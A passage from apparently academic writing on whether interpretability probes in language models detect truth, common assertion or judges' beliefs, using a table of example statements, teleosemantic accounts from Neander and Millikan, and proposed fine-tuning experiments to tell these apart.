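Ordinary test questions are unlikely to show whether a probe detects truth or what people usually say. If what people usually say is true for 98 statements out of 100, a perfect probe for common assertion will look like a truth probe that is 98 per cent accurate. Researchers need statements for which the truth differs from what people usually say.

| Statement | True? | Common in text? | Would well-informed judges accept it? |
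|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | yes |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes | no |
| Kraków is the capital of Poland (just after an unpublicised move) | yes | no | no |

The second statement separates common assertion from the other two contents, but only the third separates truth from the judges' beliefs. However, no model trained before the move could get the third right, whatever its states represented, because it had no information about the move.

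This limits what probes can show. They reveal what a state responds to, which is what matters on Neander's account. If the supposed truth feature is active for popular myths, she has reason to say that it represents something like common assertion. Millikan can say that it represents truth and misrepresents the myths, as a frog misrepresents pellets. Choosing between these descriptions on Millikan's account requires knowing which use of the state training rewarded when the truth differed from what was commonly asserted.

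Researchers could arrange this by fine-tuning two copies of one pre-trained model on questions about myths, rewarding correct answers in one copy and popular answers in the other. They could then test both copies on myths that appeared in neither set of questions. If the feature stopped responding to new myths in the first copy but not in the second, that would be evidence that training had shaped it for different things in the two copies. A third copy could be fine-tuned with judges who share a mistake that is rare in ordinary text, which would separate the judges' beliefs from both truth and common assertion. In each copy, Williams's kind of intervention would show whether later layers rely on the feature's match with the facts, with the text or with the judges' beliefs.

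The feature might match none of these exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training differs so much from a human life. A feature that researchers label "true" could track some mixture of confident style, agreement among sources and resemblance to a reference book. This mixture would usually go with truth, but people have no word for it. Researchers who compared only truth and common assertion would assign the feature whichever of the two it resembled more.
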